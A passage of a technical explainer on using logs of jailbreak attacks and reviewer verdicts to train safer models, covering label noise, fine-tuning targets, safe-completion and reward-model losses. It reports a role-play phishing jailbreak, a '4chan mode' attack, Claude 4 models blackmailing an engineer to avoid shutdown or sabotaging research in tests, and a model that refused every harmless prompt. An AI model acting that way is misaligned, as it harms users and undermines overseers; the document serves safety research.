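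The reconstruction method almost never labels a refusal as a violation, but it misses many real violations. It failed to recover the user's request for about 40% of the answers that fulfilled a harmful request. The method is therefore better for finding bad examples than for confirming that the remaining records are safe.

### Why people disagree

All of these studies treat human labels as the standard, although people also disagree with each other. In *BeaverTails*, Ji and colleagues used more than 70 crowdworkers, who agreed 81.7% of the time on whether a question-answer pair was safe. Random labels in the same proportions would agree about half the time. The crowdworkers agreed only 60.9% of the time when ranking answers by harmlessness. This low agreement is a problem for preference pairs, which require this kind of comparison.

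The DICES dataset, from 2023, made it possible to study the raters themselves. Oesterling and colleagues used a part of it in which 123 people rated each of 350 conversations and safety experts supplied a reference verdict. The researchers found a short set of rules that reproduced each rater's verdicts as closely as possible, then looked for rules that the experts' verdicts did not follow.

Some of the disagreement came from raters who misunderstood the task, such as those who blamed the model for the user's words. Some came from vague instructions, which didn't make clear how to rate a chatbot that changed the subject instead of refusing. The experts called this safe, but other raters thought the chatbot had let a harmful remark pass.

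People also have different values. Oesterling and colleagues found that when a chatbot suggested tea for a cough, which could pass for medical advice, college-educated raters tended to call the response unsafe, while less educated raters tended to call it safe. They do not claim that education caused the difference. *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of how people label AI-generated images, cites earlier findings that culture, personal experience and moral intuition influence judgements of harm.

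Replacing crowdworkers with experts may not make verdicts more reliable. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers about mental health on eight qualities, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. Reliability for the eight qualities ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a common measure where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.40 is poor. The scores may be low partly because the answers were often similar in quality, which lowers this measure. In absolute terms, the ratings deviated by about half a point on a five-point scale. But the experts agreed least on some of the most dangerous cases, with a deviation of 0.60 for suicidal thoughts compared with 0.46 for ADHD.

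Much of the disagreement was systematic. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for how clearly the model stated its limits, because they wanted it to say outright that it was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the model recommended professional help and didn't claim to offer therapy. When the second gave a 4, the first gave a 2 in 96% of cases, and averaging those scores would produce a 3, which neither rater thought was right.

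Language models used as raters also disagree with one another. Oesterling and colleagues had five of them label answers about drugs and weapons from *BeaverTails*, and any two disagreed on roughly 10–20% of the answers.

### Better labels and what they cost

One remedy is to ask several reviewers and take the majority verdict. If three reviewers are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. In the log of 100,000 records, this would raise the share of "violation" verdicts that are right from 77% to 93%, but it would triple the amount of reading. It would not recover the 200 violations that the check missed.

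Mistakes are rarely independent, though. All seven automated judges caught a smaller share of unsafe answers on C-SafeQA's acrostics, in which the first characters of successive lines spell out a hidden message. A vote among those judges would not fix that. Yang and colleagues use agreement among several models only as a first step, and three safety experts then audit part of the labels blind.

People and models can also label together. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, a follow-up to *BeaverTails* with 265,000 questions and answers, had GPT-4 suggest a label and explain it before one of 28 annotators decided. The work then went through several rounds of inspection:

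- GPT-4 checked 20% of each batch, and a batch in which fewer than 80% of the labels passed went back for complete relabelling.
- Human inspectors checked another 10%, of which at least 85% had to pass.
- Researchers checked 5–10% of the final batch, again with a threshold of 85%.

Agreement ranged from 82.3%, between crowdworkers and GPT-4, to 88.2%, between the project manager and the researchers. These numbers are hard to compare with those of *BeaverTails*, because annotators who have just read GPT-4's opinion may adopt it. Hiding that opinion on a random subset of records would show how much of the agreement comes from copying. A batch can also pass inspection even if the inspectors judge up to 15% of its labels wrong.

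The annotators also graded the severity of each violation. People can deal with minor harm themselves, moderate harm needs professionals or the authorities, and severe harm affects whole groups and needs a national or international response. These grades distinguish a mass attack from a petty scam, which would otherwise both be labeled "violation". A classifier trained on this dataset got 93% of safe-or-unsafe decisions right, but only 85% of severity decisions. When it labeled something minor harm, it was right only about half the time.

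Severity scales also differ between logs, so a developer who merges logs has to regrade them. Oathout and colleagues rate a working attack tool as critical if the user named a single victim, whereas *PKU-SafeRLHF* reserves its top level for harm to groups. The phishing email in the running example has severity 2, but it could be a 1 in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, which lists stealing one person's information as minor harm.

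Where people disagree for good reasons, a developer can keep every verdict instead of only the majority's. If three of five reviewers say "violation", the developer can train on the record with a value of 0.6 or leave it out until someone settles the question. Jafari and colleagues recommend training methods that learn from disagreement, although their study measures disagreement and does not train a model on it. Oesterling and colleagues found that a majority vote in DICES removed objections that particular groups of raters shared. Their work also shows why a developer should first find the cause of the disagreement. If a reviewer judged the user instead of the model, the verdict is a mistake and isn't worth keeping as a minority opinion.

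None of this finds the violations that the check missed, so reviewers again have to read a random sample of unflagged records, which is tedious. In the example, the 93,300 unflagged records contain 200 violations, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about two, with a 12% chance of none. Reviewers who are wrong 10% of the time would also report about 100 harmless records as violations. Taking their verdicts at face value would put the violation rate among unflagged records at about 10%, when the true rate is 0.2%. Experts therefore have to recheck every violation that the audit reports.

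*A Coin Flip for Safety* leaves unflagged answers unlabelled on the grounds that almost all would be harmless, so its data can't show how many violations the first judge missed. An audit needs less labelling if it samples more heavily from records that scored just below the check's threshold and corrects for this in the estimate. It should still include some records with very low scores, because an attack that the check fails to detect at all may score close to zero.

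### When the rules change

Even a correct verdict can go out of date. Suppose a developer decides that security trainers may have sample phishing emails, as long as these carry a visible warning and no working link. Such samples will still be labeled "violation" in older records, and a model trained on those records will learn the old rule. If the developer makes the rules stricter, some answers it now forbids will still be labeled "no violation". Inspectors who check the labels against the old guidelines won't find these errors.

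To find the records affected by a rule change, a developer needs to know which version of the rules each reviewer used and which rule each verdict rests on. Yang and colleagues, for example, split their policy into 269 risks and wrote each original prompt to test one of them, which links each prompt to a specific risk in the policy.

When the rules change, an automated judge that takes a written policy as input, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, can re-judge the flagged records under the new rules. People should read the records whose verdict changes, and a random sample of the others in case the judge misapplied the new wording. If a rule has become stricter, the unflagged records also need to be searched, because the old check did not cover the new violations.

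When the rules change, new verdicts affect everything the developer made from the old ones. The better answer in a preference pair may now be the worse one, and a reward model trained on the old verdicts will keep rewarding answers that fit the old rules until the developer retrains it. Violation rates from before and after the change are comparable only if the developer judges both sets of answers by the same rules. It therefore makes sense to add the new verdict to the record and keep the old one.

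All of this requires the original text, but a developer may have only the score left when the rules change. Nobody could then check whether the new rules would allow the phishing email.

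## Fine-tuning on attack prompts with better answers

To train on the phishing record with supervised fine-tuning, a developer keeps the role-play prompt and replaces the phishing email with a better answer. Finding that answer is most of the work. The model will learn the answer's tone, length and reasoning along with the decision not to write the email.

### What the training changes

A model writes one token at a time, and at each position it gives every possible token a probability. Fine-tuning raises the probabilities of the tokens in the new answer by reducing a number called the loss. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, give the standard formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

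L(θ) = −Σ log p(yₜ | q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ).

The sum runs over every token of every answer in the training set, and the symbols mean the following:

- q is the prompt, here the role-play request.
- y is the new answer, yₜ is its token at position t, and y₁ … yₜ₋₁ are the tokens before that one.
- θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.
- p is the probability the model gives to the token yₜ after reading the prompt and the answer so far.

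Suppose the new answer begins with "I", but the model would most likely write "Subject:" and gives "I" a probability of 2%. That token adds −log 0.02, or about 3.9, to the loss. If training raises the probability to 60%, the token adds about 0.5. The probabilities at each position add up to 1, so "Subject:" becomes less likely. The phishing email isn't in the loss formula, so the model learns to avoid it only by learning to write something else.

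The loss also excludes the prompt, so the model doesn't learn to write attacks. *STAR-S* (2026) applies the same idea to the reasoning a model writes before its answer. It leaves a flawed opening passage in the training example but excludes it from the loss, so the model learns to continue after the mistake without learning to make it. A developer could probably do the same with the first line of the phishing email to teach the model to stop after a bad start.

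The formula gives every token the same weight, although the first few largely decide whether the model complies. Fu and colleagues gave a small model 500 harmful prompts and compared its token probabilities with those of a copy that had safety instructions. The two differed most over the first ten tokens, and the gap shrank after about the thirtieth. In a 300-token answer, the first ten tokens make up only 3% of the terms in the sum, though they can contribute more than 3% of the loss because unlikely tokens add more to it. Ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers still left a substantial gap between the model and the copy with instructions.

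Fu and colleagues therefore let the model write its own answers during training and use the instructed copy to correct its probabilities at each token. This targets the early tokens better, but the model has to keep generating new answers throughout training, whereas ordinary fine-tuning uses answers the developer prepares once.

### Where the better answer comes from

A person can write the new answer. In the phishing record, the character might say that he no longer writes such emails and then explain how his victims could have spotted them. Writing answers by hand gives the developer the most control, but it is slow, and the writer's style will differ from the model's. Fu and colleagues argue that training on such unfamiliar text can damage a model's reasoning.

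A larger model can also write the answers cheaply, but they may be just as unfamiliar to the model in training. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) instead had the model write its own answers. They measured how predictable different training answers were to Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, using perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. The model's own answers had a perplexity of 1.55, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 65%. Answers in STAR-1, a dataset written with a larger model's help, had a perplexity of 7.35, which corresponds to about 14%.

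Training a model on another model's answers can also hurt its performance when the two are similar in size. Qwen3-1.7B's average score on reasoning tests fell by 22.6 percentage points when Lee and colleagues trained it on answers from a DeepSeek model of about the same size.

The simplest way to get a safe answer from the model itself is to sample many replies to the same prompt and keep a safe one. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, took 5,000 adversarial prompts and sampled 64 answers to each from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Three automated judges voted on every answer. The model never failed on 2,607 of the prompts and always failed on five. For each of the other 2,388, Gupta and colleagues picked a safe answer at random as the training target.

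Training on the half of these prompts with the highest harmful rates cut the attack success rate on a separate test from 11.5% to 2.1%, but the model also began to refuse many harmless requests that looked like attacks.

Repeated sampling is less likely to find a safe answer as the harmful rate rises. If 95% of the answers to a prompt are harmful, 64 samples have a 96% chance of including a safe one. At 99%, the chance is only 47%. A log of confirmed violations probably contains more prompts with high harmful rates than the collection Gupta and colleagues used, because each prompt in the log has already produced a harmful answer at least once.

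The judge's mistakes also matter more on these prompts. If 95 of 100 answers are harmful, a judge that misses 5% of harmful answers would pass about five harmful answers along with the five safe ones. A developer who picked at random from the answers marked safe would then train on a phishing email about half the time. The most useful prompts for training therefore need the most careful checking, and a person should probably read their new answers.

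A bad selection rule can produce poor training data even if the judge makes no mistakes. Lee and colleagues also tested a version of repeated sampling that took five answers to each prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. If 90% of a model's answers to a prompt are safe, the prompt has a 59% chance of staying in the set. If 30% are safe, the chance is 0.2%. The rule therefore removes nearly all the prompts that the model usually answers unsafely, and training on the rest didn't help. On Qwen3-8B, the average of three harmful-answer rates and one over-refusal rate rose from 19.6% to 21.3%.

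### Instructions that disappear before training

A developer can also tell the model how to answer, then delete the instruction before training. Lee and colleagues put a short text before each harmful prompt: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." The model wrote its reasoning and a refusal, and the safety classifier Llama Guard filtered out any answer it classified as unsafe. Each training example paired the original prompt with the new answer, so the model learned to respond as if it had seen the instruction. For harmless prompts, Lee and colleagues used the model's ordinary answers.

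They compared this with other sources of answers. The results for Qwen3-8B were as follows:

| Source of the new answers | Harmful answers on HarmBench | Harmful answers on WildJailbreak | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 35.1% | 38.4% | 76.1% |
| Refusals with a fixed line of reasoning | 24.4% | 28.1% | 78.0% |
| A larger model (SafeChain) | 41.2% | 36.4% | 78.7% |
| A larger model, best 1,000 examples (STAR-1) | 24.4% | 29.3% | 78.6% |
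| The model itself, under the refusal instruction | 9.1% | 7.4% | 78.4% |

SafeChain is the fairest comparison because its answers respond to the same prompts, while the other two methods also differ in their training data. None of the methods harmed reasoning on this model. But on the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, SafeChain lowered the reasoning score from 45.0% to 39.9%, while training on the model's own answers lowered it only to 44.0%.

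The table probably overstates somewhat the benefit of training on the model's own answers. Llama Guard both selected those answers and graded the harmfulness tests, so the model may partly have learned what Llama Guard accepts. On an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, training on STAR-1 led to fewer harmful answers than training on the model's own answers, but also to a lower reasoning score.

Some instructions work better than others. Fu and colleagues wrote 30 candidates and measured how often each one turned an unsafe answer into a safe one before any training. They then trained three models with three of the instructions, whose rates ranged from 9% to 78%. In all three models, the instruction with the highest rate led to the least harmful behavior after training. A developer can easily run the same test on logged prompts. The test applies directly to Fu and colleagues' training method,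 and it seems likely to help with Lee and colleagues' method too.

The instruction also has to match the prompt. *EOPSA* (2026) uses one instruction for harmful prompts, which requires a refusal with "absolutely no partial compliance", and another for harmless prompts, which forbids refusals and safety disclaimers. If a log wrongly labels the bank trainer's request as an attack, the model will follow the instruction and refuse, even if it would have answered well without it. The label therefore has to come from a verdict on the request, not on the old answer.

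The log is also useful for writing the instruction. In *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025), a model drafts a guideline from the harmful prompts it failed to refuse and the harmless ones it refused by mistake. It then answers using that guideline, and fine-tuning teaches it to behave the same way without the guideline.

Consistency training instead gets a new answer by removing the attack from the prompt. The developer takes the role-play out of the phishing prompt, asks plainly for a phishing email, and uses the model's refusal as the training answer for the original prompt. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) points out that this avoids stale data, because the current model generates a fresh answer each time. The method can't fix a model that also complies with the plain request.

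### Critique and revision

All of these methods discard the phishing email. A developer can instead have a model critique the email and then rewrite it. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) made this approach well known, using red-team prompts.

Anthropic started with a model it had trained to be helpful but had not trained to avoid harm. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends an app. Given a fixed instruction to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, the model responds that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbor's privacy and might be against the law. After a second instruction to rewrite the answer, it advises against the idea and mentions the legal risk. The training example contains only the user's question and the rewritten answer.

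Bai and colleagues wrote 16 versions of these instructions, which they called principles, and drew one at random for each round. They used 42,496 prompts that people had written, including those in the dataset of Ganguli and colleagues, and had a model generate 140,335 more. Each prompt went through four rounds, and they trained on all four rewritten answers, about 731,000 examples in total. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on two answers to each of 135,296 ordinary requests.

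The first rewrite usually removed most of the harm. Further rewrites scored better on harmlessness but worse on helpfulness. The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, and large models did about as well without them. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques anyway, partly because they make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

Fine-tuning on the rewritten answers was the first half of Bai and colleagues' method. Crowdworkers still found the resulting model more harmful than one Anthropic had trained with RLHF on human judgements of harm. The second half was reinforcement learning with judgements from a model.

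When Anthropic had earlier asked crowdworkers to choose the less harmful of two answers, they tended to choose evasive ones. Models trained on those choices often gave stock replies such as "I can't answer that". To correct this bias in the human judgements, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers in the new tests to prefer an answer that explained its objection whenever two answers were equally harmless.

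### Refusing or answering safely

The new answer to the phishing prompt could be a flat refusal. It is easy to write and check, but it gives the user nothing, even if they only wanted a scene for a crime novel. It also trains the model to decide from the request alone whether to help.

OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* illustrates the weakness with a question about setting off fireworks. The user asks for the electrical details in dry technical language, and o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse harmful requests, answers in full. In the accompanying paper of the same title, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) reworded the question to sound slightly more suspicious, and o3 refused even though the question asked for the same information.

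OpenAI instead trained GPT-5 to judge its own answer, an approach it calls safe-completion. When asked the technical version, GPT-5 withheld the figures, pointed to the relevant safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

In the fine-tuning stage, the model first reads each prompt with the written policy for the relevant type of harm. It then chooses whether to answer fully, give general guidance without usable detail, or decline with a reason and an alternative. A judge model filters out unsafe answers, and training pairs the rest with their original prompts, leaving out the policy.

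Reinforcement learning then produces most of the change in the model's behavior. A reward model scores each answer for safety, s, and helpfulness, h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is h × s. With invented scores, the phishing email might get 0.9 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might get 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. If the character declines and explains how people catch such emails, the answer might get 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. Helpfulness includes offering safe alternatives, so the model can earn a reward without doing what the user asked.

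The change also required new rules. OpenAI's old policy on wrongdoing depended on whether the user was asking for advice or instructions. Under the new policy, an answer breaks the rules if it would make harm materially easier. A user who states a clear intention to harm someone still gets a refusal. A general answer to a suspicious question can now be acceptable, so older verdicts on such answers need to be reviewed again.

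Yuan and colleagues tested both approaches on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with four answers to each. GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering, gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 points on malicious ones. The two models differ in many other ways, so Yuan and colleagues also trained a pair of smaller models that differed only in their safety training. In that comparison, safe-completion improved safety on ambiguous requests and left it about the same on malicious ones.

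Human reviewers then compared answers to 2,000 prompts, without seeing OpenAI's policy:

| Comparison | Rated safe | Rated more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Smaller model, safe-completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

Unsafe answers also became less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

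Some of the improvement in helpfulness follows from the grading scale. The automated grader gave a flat refusal a score of 1 out of 4 and a refusal with safety advice a 2. On malicious prompts, the smaller safe-completion model gained a little more than one point, so much of that gain could come from adding advice to refusals. But human reviewers, who did not use this scale, also preferred the safe-completion answers.

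The experiments don't separate fine-tuning from reinforcement learning, so a developer can't learn from them how much fine-tuning on better answers would achieve alone. *SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used only fine-tuning. The model rewrites a sensitive request to bring out a legitimate need behind it, then revises its original answer to meet that need. It is then fine-tuned on the original request paired with the revised answer. An automated judge found Llama-3.1-8B's new answers more helpful in 89.7% of cases and less helpful in 9.1%, with almost no change in safety. Two Mistral models did not benefit. The requests were mostly direct questions, not jailbreaks, and an attacker could exploit a model that assumes good intentions.

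*ALTSTEER* (2026) is more cautious. It doesn't change which requests a model refuses, but tries to make the refusals more constructive. This seems a sensible default for the worst records in a log, where even general guidance might help an attacker. For the phishing prompt, an answer that explains the warning signs is probably better than a bare refusal.

### Teaching Claude Why

The choice of answer can also determine whether a model learns anything beyond the training cases. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with a failure in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Other scenarios tempted the models to sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. These scenarios are not jailbreaks, because no user asks for anything harmful, but Anthropic faced the same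 training problem. It had prompts on which its models failed and needed better answers to them.

Kutasov and colleagues think the main cause was a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations, while the tests had the model act on its own with software tools. In this unfamiliar situation, the model seems to have relied on what it learned in pre-training, which included many stories about AI that end badly. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

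#### Right actions and good reasons

Kutasov and colleagues first had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios like the failed tests. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which a judge model confirmed that the assistant had resisted the temptation to misbehave. The average rate of misaligned behavior across the three kinds of test fell only from 22% to 15%. Filtering the transcripts with the reward model that Anthropic used for RLHF instead worked even worse. The researchers believe that this model was also poor at judging how to behave in these situations.

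The researchers then had the model write new answers with an added instruction to think carefully about its role, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They removed the instruction before training. With the best version, misaligned behavior fell to about 3%, and with almost three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

The assistant behaved well in both datasets but explained itself differently in each. In one transcript from the first dataset, an AI that assesses damage to ships has a chance to sabotage a competing system. It declines, but writes mostly about its goals and the competitor's faults. In a transcript from the second, an AI considers falsifying performance data. It explains that this would be deceptive, says the measure it is judged by is unfair, and decides to raise the matter openly. These explanations appeared in the visible answer because the researchers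 had turned off the model's separate reasoning.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from good reasons than from good actions alone. The gap between 15% and 3% supports this conclusion, and it was similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts. The added instruction could have changed other things about the answers, such as their length, so the comparison doesn't prove that the reasons caused the gap.

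The result fits the all-five-safe experiment by Lee and colleagues, in which filtering a model's ordinary answers also achieved little. Filtering can only select from answers the model would already give, while an instruction can get it to give better ones.

#### Advice about other people's dilemmas

The most efficient dataset didn't resemble the tests. In it, a user asks Claude for advice about a dilemma, usually one where breaking a rule or avoiding oversight would help them reach a reasonable goal. In one example, the head of cybersecurity for a power grid wants automated defenses to act more often without human approval, because attackers are exploiting the delay it causes. Claude declines to name a new threshold for acting without approval. It asks what caused an earlier blackout and suggests letting the system take small, reversible steps by itself while people approve the larger ones.

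To produce each example, Claude first turned a section of its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave, into a scenario. It drafted and improved the user's message, then answered it under an added instruction. Finally, it reviewed the whole conversation against the constitution and rewrote the answer.

Three million tokens of this material reduced misaligned behavior about as much as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios did. Without the final rewrite, the rate of misaligned behavior was 19%, barely below the original 22%, so the advice format achieved little by itself. Skipping the step that improved the user's message raised the rate only to 2%, a difference within the margin of error. A developer with a limited budget would therefore do better to improve the answers before the prompts.

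The model trained on the advice dataset also had the best overall score on a broader automated audit, which covered many kinds of misbehavior. It did better than the models trained on either the small or the large set of test-like scenarios.

#### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents instead of example answers. They generated articles and other documents about Claude's constitution, along with stories about AIs that behave well, and used them as if they were pre-training data. None of the stories was about the test scenarios. Training on a large, carefully built collection of these documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These figures cover only the blackmail test and a different starting model, so they aren't comparable with the 22%.

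The benefit lasted through further reinforcement learning on harmlessness. It is less clear whether the benefit would survive extensive training on other tasks. Anthropic says it did not test this in later work, in which AI agents designed training to fix ten alignment failures.

Another experiment used a method that is easier to apply to a log. The researchers took existing harmful requests and jailbreaks, left the user's message unchanged, and added descriptions of software tools and more varied background instructions. The tools were never useful for the request, but including these versions in reinforcement learning still made the model improve faster on the agent tests. A developer could put the phishing prompt in several such settings without writing a new attack.

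#### When to train on the failed cases

Kutasov and colleagues consider it risky to train on scenarios that resemble the tests, because a model can learn to behave well in those scenarios while still misbehaving elsewhere, and the tests would then no longer reveal the problem. When Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from the training data, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) has since described other failures in frontier models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud, which a low blackmail rate does little to rule out.

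However, Kutasov and colleagues think that training directly on the failed cases is sensible for a narrow problem, such as a specific jailbreak. They don't explain the distinction at length, but the phishing record suggests a reason. If the model refuses a plain request for a phishing email and writes one only in role-play, the developer knows fairly precisely what to fix and can address it directly by training on role-play prompts with better answers.

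Before training, the developer can test whether the problem goes beyond role-play by making the same request with several other techniques. If the model also writes the email when the user claims to be a teacher or asks for it in Morse code, training on role-play alone would remove only the symptom the developer noticed.

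## Turning verdicts into rewards

Supervised fine-tuning discards the phishing email, but a reward model can learn from it. How well the model learns depends on the form of the reviewers' verdicts and how many of them are wrong.

### Labels and pairs

At its simplest, the verdict is a yes/no label that marks the email as harmful. To make a preference pair, the developer matches the email with a safe answer, such as the one in which the character declines and explains how people recognize phishing.

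A label records whether an answer breaks the rules but not how badly, so a clumsy phishing email and a convincing one get the same label. Ranking answers in pairs can capture that difference, but both answers in a pair may break the rules. Severity ratings can provide extra pairs. If the log contains two answers to the role-play prompt, rated severity 3 and severity 1, the one rated 1 is better, although the assistant should write neither.

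The choice of the safe answer matters because a reward model can learn any difference between the better and worse answers. If every safe answer opens with an apology and no phishing email does, an apology may be enough to earn a high score. The bank trainer's harmless request would then get an apology too.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

Most reward models learn from pairs with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, use it in its standard form. If the reward model gives answer A the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the predicted probability that a reviewer prefers A is

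p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

When the reviewer did prefer A, the loss for the pair is −ln p. Suppose the safe answer scores 2 and the phishing email scores 1. The gap is 1, exp(−1) is 0.37, and p is 1/1.37, or 73%. The loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. Other gaps give the following values:

| Lead of the preferred answer | Predicted preference | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
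| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

Training changes the reward model's weights to widen the gap, and the size of the change scales with 1 − p. This factor is 0.27 at a gap of 1 and 0.95 at a gap of −3, so the pairs where the reward model disagrees most with the reviewer's label have the most influence. That is useful when the labels are right, but it also gives the most influence to wrong labels that the reward model correctly disagrees with.

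The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score wouldn't change the result, so a score of 4 doesn't mean that an answer is safe.

### What wrong labels do

Suppose reviewers flip a share e of the labels at random, on pairs where one answer is clearly better. The average loss is then

−(1 − e)·ln p − e·ln(1 − p),

which is lowest when p equals 1 − e. The best-fitting gap is therefore ln((1 − e)/e). With 10% of the labels wrong, it is ln 9, or 2.2. With 25% wrong, it is ln 3, or 1.1. If all the labels were right, no gap would be large enough, and the scores would keep moving apart for as long as training lasted.

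Random mistakes leave the order intact until half of the labels are wrong, but a smaller gap matters when the developer combines safety with other goals. Suppose a helpfulness score favors the phishing email by 1.5 because the user asked for it. A safety gap of 2.2 would outweigh that, but with a gap of 1.1, training would reward the assistant for writing the email.

Reviewers and automated checks tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases, so their errors are not random. In the earlier example of a log with 100,000 records, 23% of the "violation" verdicts were wrong. If those errors were spread evenly, the best-fitting gap would still be 1.2, but they would more likely be concentrated on benign lookalikes. If 60% of the labels on requests like the bank trainer's are wrong, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.4, and the reward model learns to score the wrong answer higher. Collecting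 more labels in the same way would only make this wrong estimate more certain. A developer should therefore estimate e separately for lookalikes by having experts recheck a random sample of them.

### One score for everything

Attacks can produce pairs directly, as in Anthropic's 2022 red-team study. At every turn, Ganguli and colleagues showed the tester two answers and asked which was more harmful, leaving the meaning of "harmful" to the tester's judgement. They then trained a preference model, their name for a reward model, on the choices from attacks on one model and on separate comparisons of helpfulness.

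The preference model provided the reward for RLHF and the scores for rejection sampling, in which the assistant wrote 16 answers and the tester saw only the two with the best scores. In all, 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks on these two kinds of model and on two kinds that didn't use the preference model, each in three sizes.

Only the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, but this result rests on the preference model's scores, which RLHF trains models to raise. The testers' ratings of their own success showed no clear trend with size. Rejection sampling made models the hardest to attack overall, apparently because it chose evasive answers. When three reviewers re-rated 1,000 of the attacks, their agreement with the testers and each other was only 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which suggests that the testers' ratings were noisy.

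Ganguli and colleagues also attacked their models informally and found a weakness to role-play that the public dataset doesn't cover. The RLHF model complied when asked to enter "4chan mode", named after a notoriously offensive web forum. A reward model can give a low score to a bad role-play answer that wasn't in its training data, but that score has no effect if the assistant is never trained on such prompts.

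A single score also depends on the balance of the pairs. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI experiment in which annotators rated four answers to each of several thousand safety-related prompts, some of them harmless. The first assistant trained on these ratings got a perfect safety score, but it also refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation.

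This happened because only a third of the harmless prompts had a refusal among their bad answers. Across the data, refusals appeared as good answers three times as often as they did as bad ones, and the reward model learned to score a needless refusal almost as highly as a helpful answer. The safety data made up 1% of the reward model's training set. Mu and colleagues fixed the problem by replacing one of the worse answers to each harmless prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. An attack log probably has a more extreme version of this imbalance, because a refusal is an acceptable answer to most of its prompts.

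### A separate score for harm

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai and colleagues asked raters to judge separately which answer in each pair was more helpful and which was less harmful. The phishing email can be rated both more helpful and more harmful, so raters don't have to weigh helpfulness against harm. They agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when other raters gave one overall preference. If the disagreements came only from random, independent mistakes, each rater would be wrong about 21% of the time on safety and 26% on the overall preference. But many of the disagreements were probably about pairs with no clear winner.

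The helpfulness choices train an ordinary reward model. The safety choices train a cost model, in which a higher score means more harm. Raters also label each answer as harmful or not, and the cost model's loss uses both kinds of judgement:

loss = −ln σ(c₁ − c₂) − ln σ(s₁·c₁) − ln σ(s₂·c₂)

- c₁ is the cost of the more harmful answer and c₂ the cost of the other one.
- s₁ and s₂ are the labels, +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless.
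- σ(x) is 1/(1 + exp(−x)), the function from the Bradley–Terry formula.

Suppose the phishing email has a cost of 1.5 and the safe answer a cost of −1. The three terms are then 0.08, 0.20 and 0.31, which add up to 0.59. If both costs were 2 points higher, the gap and the first term would stay the same, but the safe answer's cost would be on the wrong side of zero and the total would rise to 1.42. The pairs constrain only the gap between the costs, while the labels make zero the line between harmless and harmful.

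This line let Dai and colleagues set a limit on harm instead of a fixed penalty. They train the assistant to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost below a threshold. The assistant maximizes r − λc, where r is the helpfulness score, c is the cost and λ is a weight that changes during training. The weight rises while the average cost is too high and can fall once the assistant meets the limit.

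Suppose the phishing email scores 3 for helpfulness and the safe answer scores 1, with the costs above. At λ = 0.5, the email's reward is 2.25 and the safe answer's is 1.5, so training favors the email. At λ = 1, the email's reward is 1.5 and the safe answer's is 2. Training favors the safe answer whenever λ is above 0.8, but the developer doesn't have to know that number in advance.

Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B, a small open model with little safety training, through three rounds of further training. From the second round on, researchers attacked the current model and added the successful prompts to the training data. On an evaluation set that included some of these attacks, the share of answers that crowdworkers called harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Both people and GPT-4 also judged the model more helpful than before.

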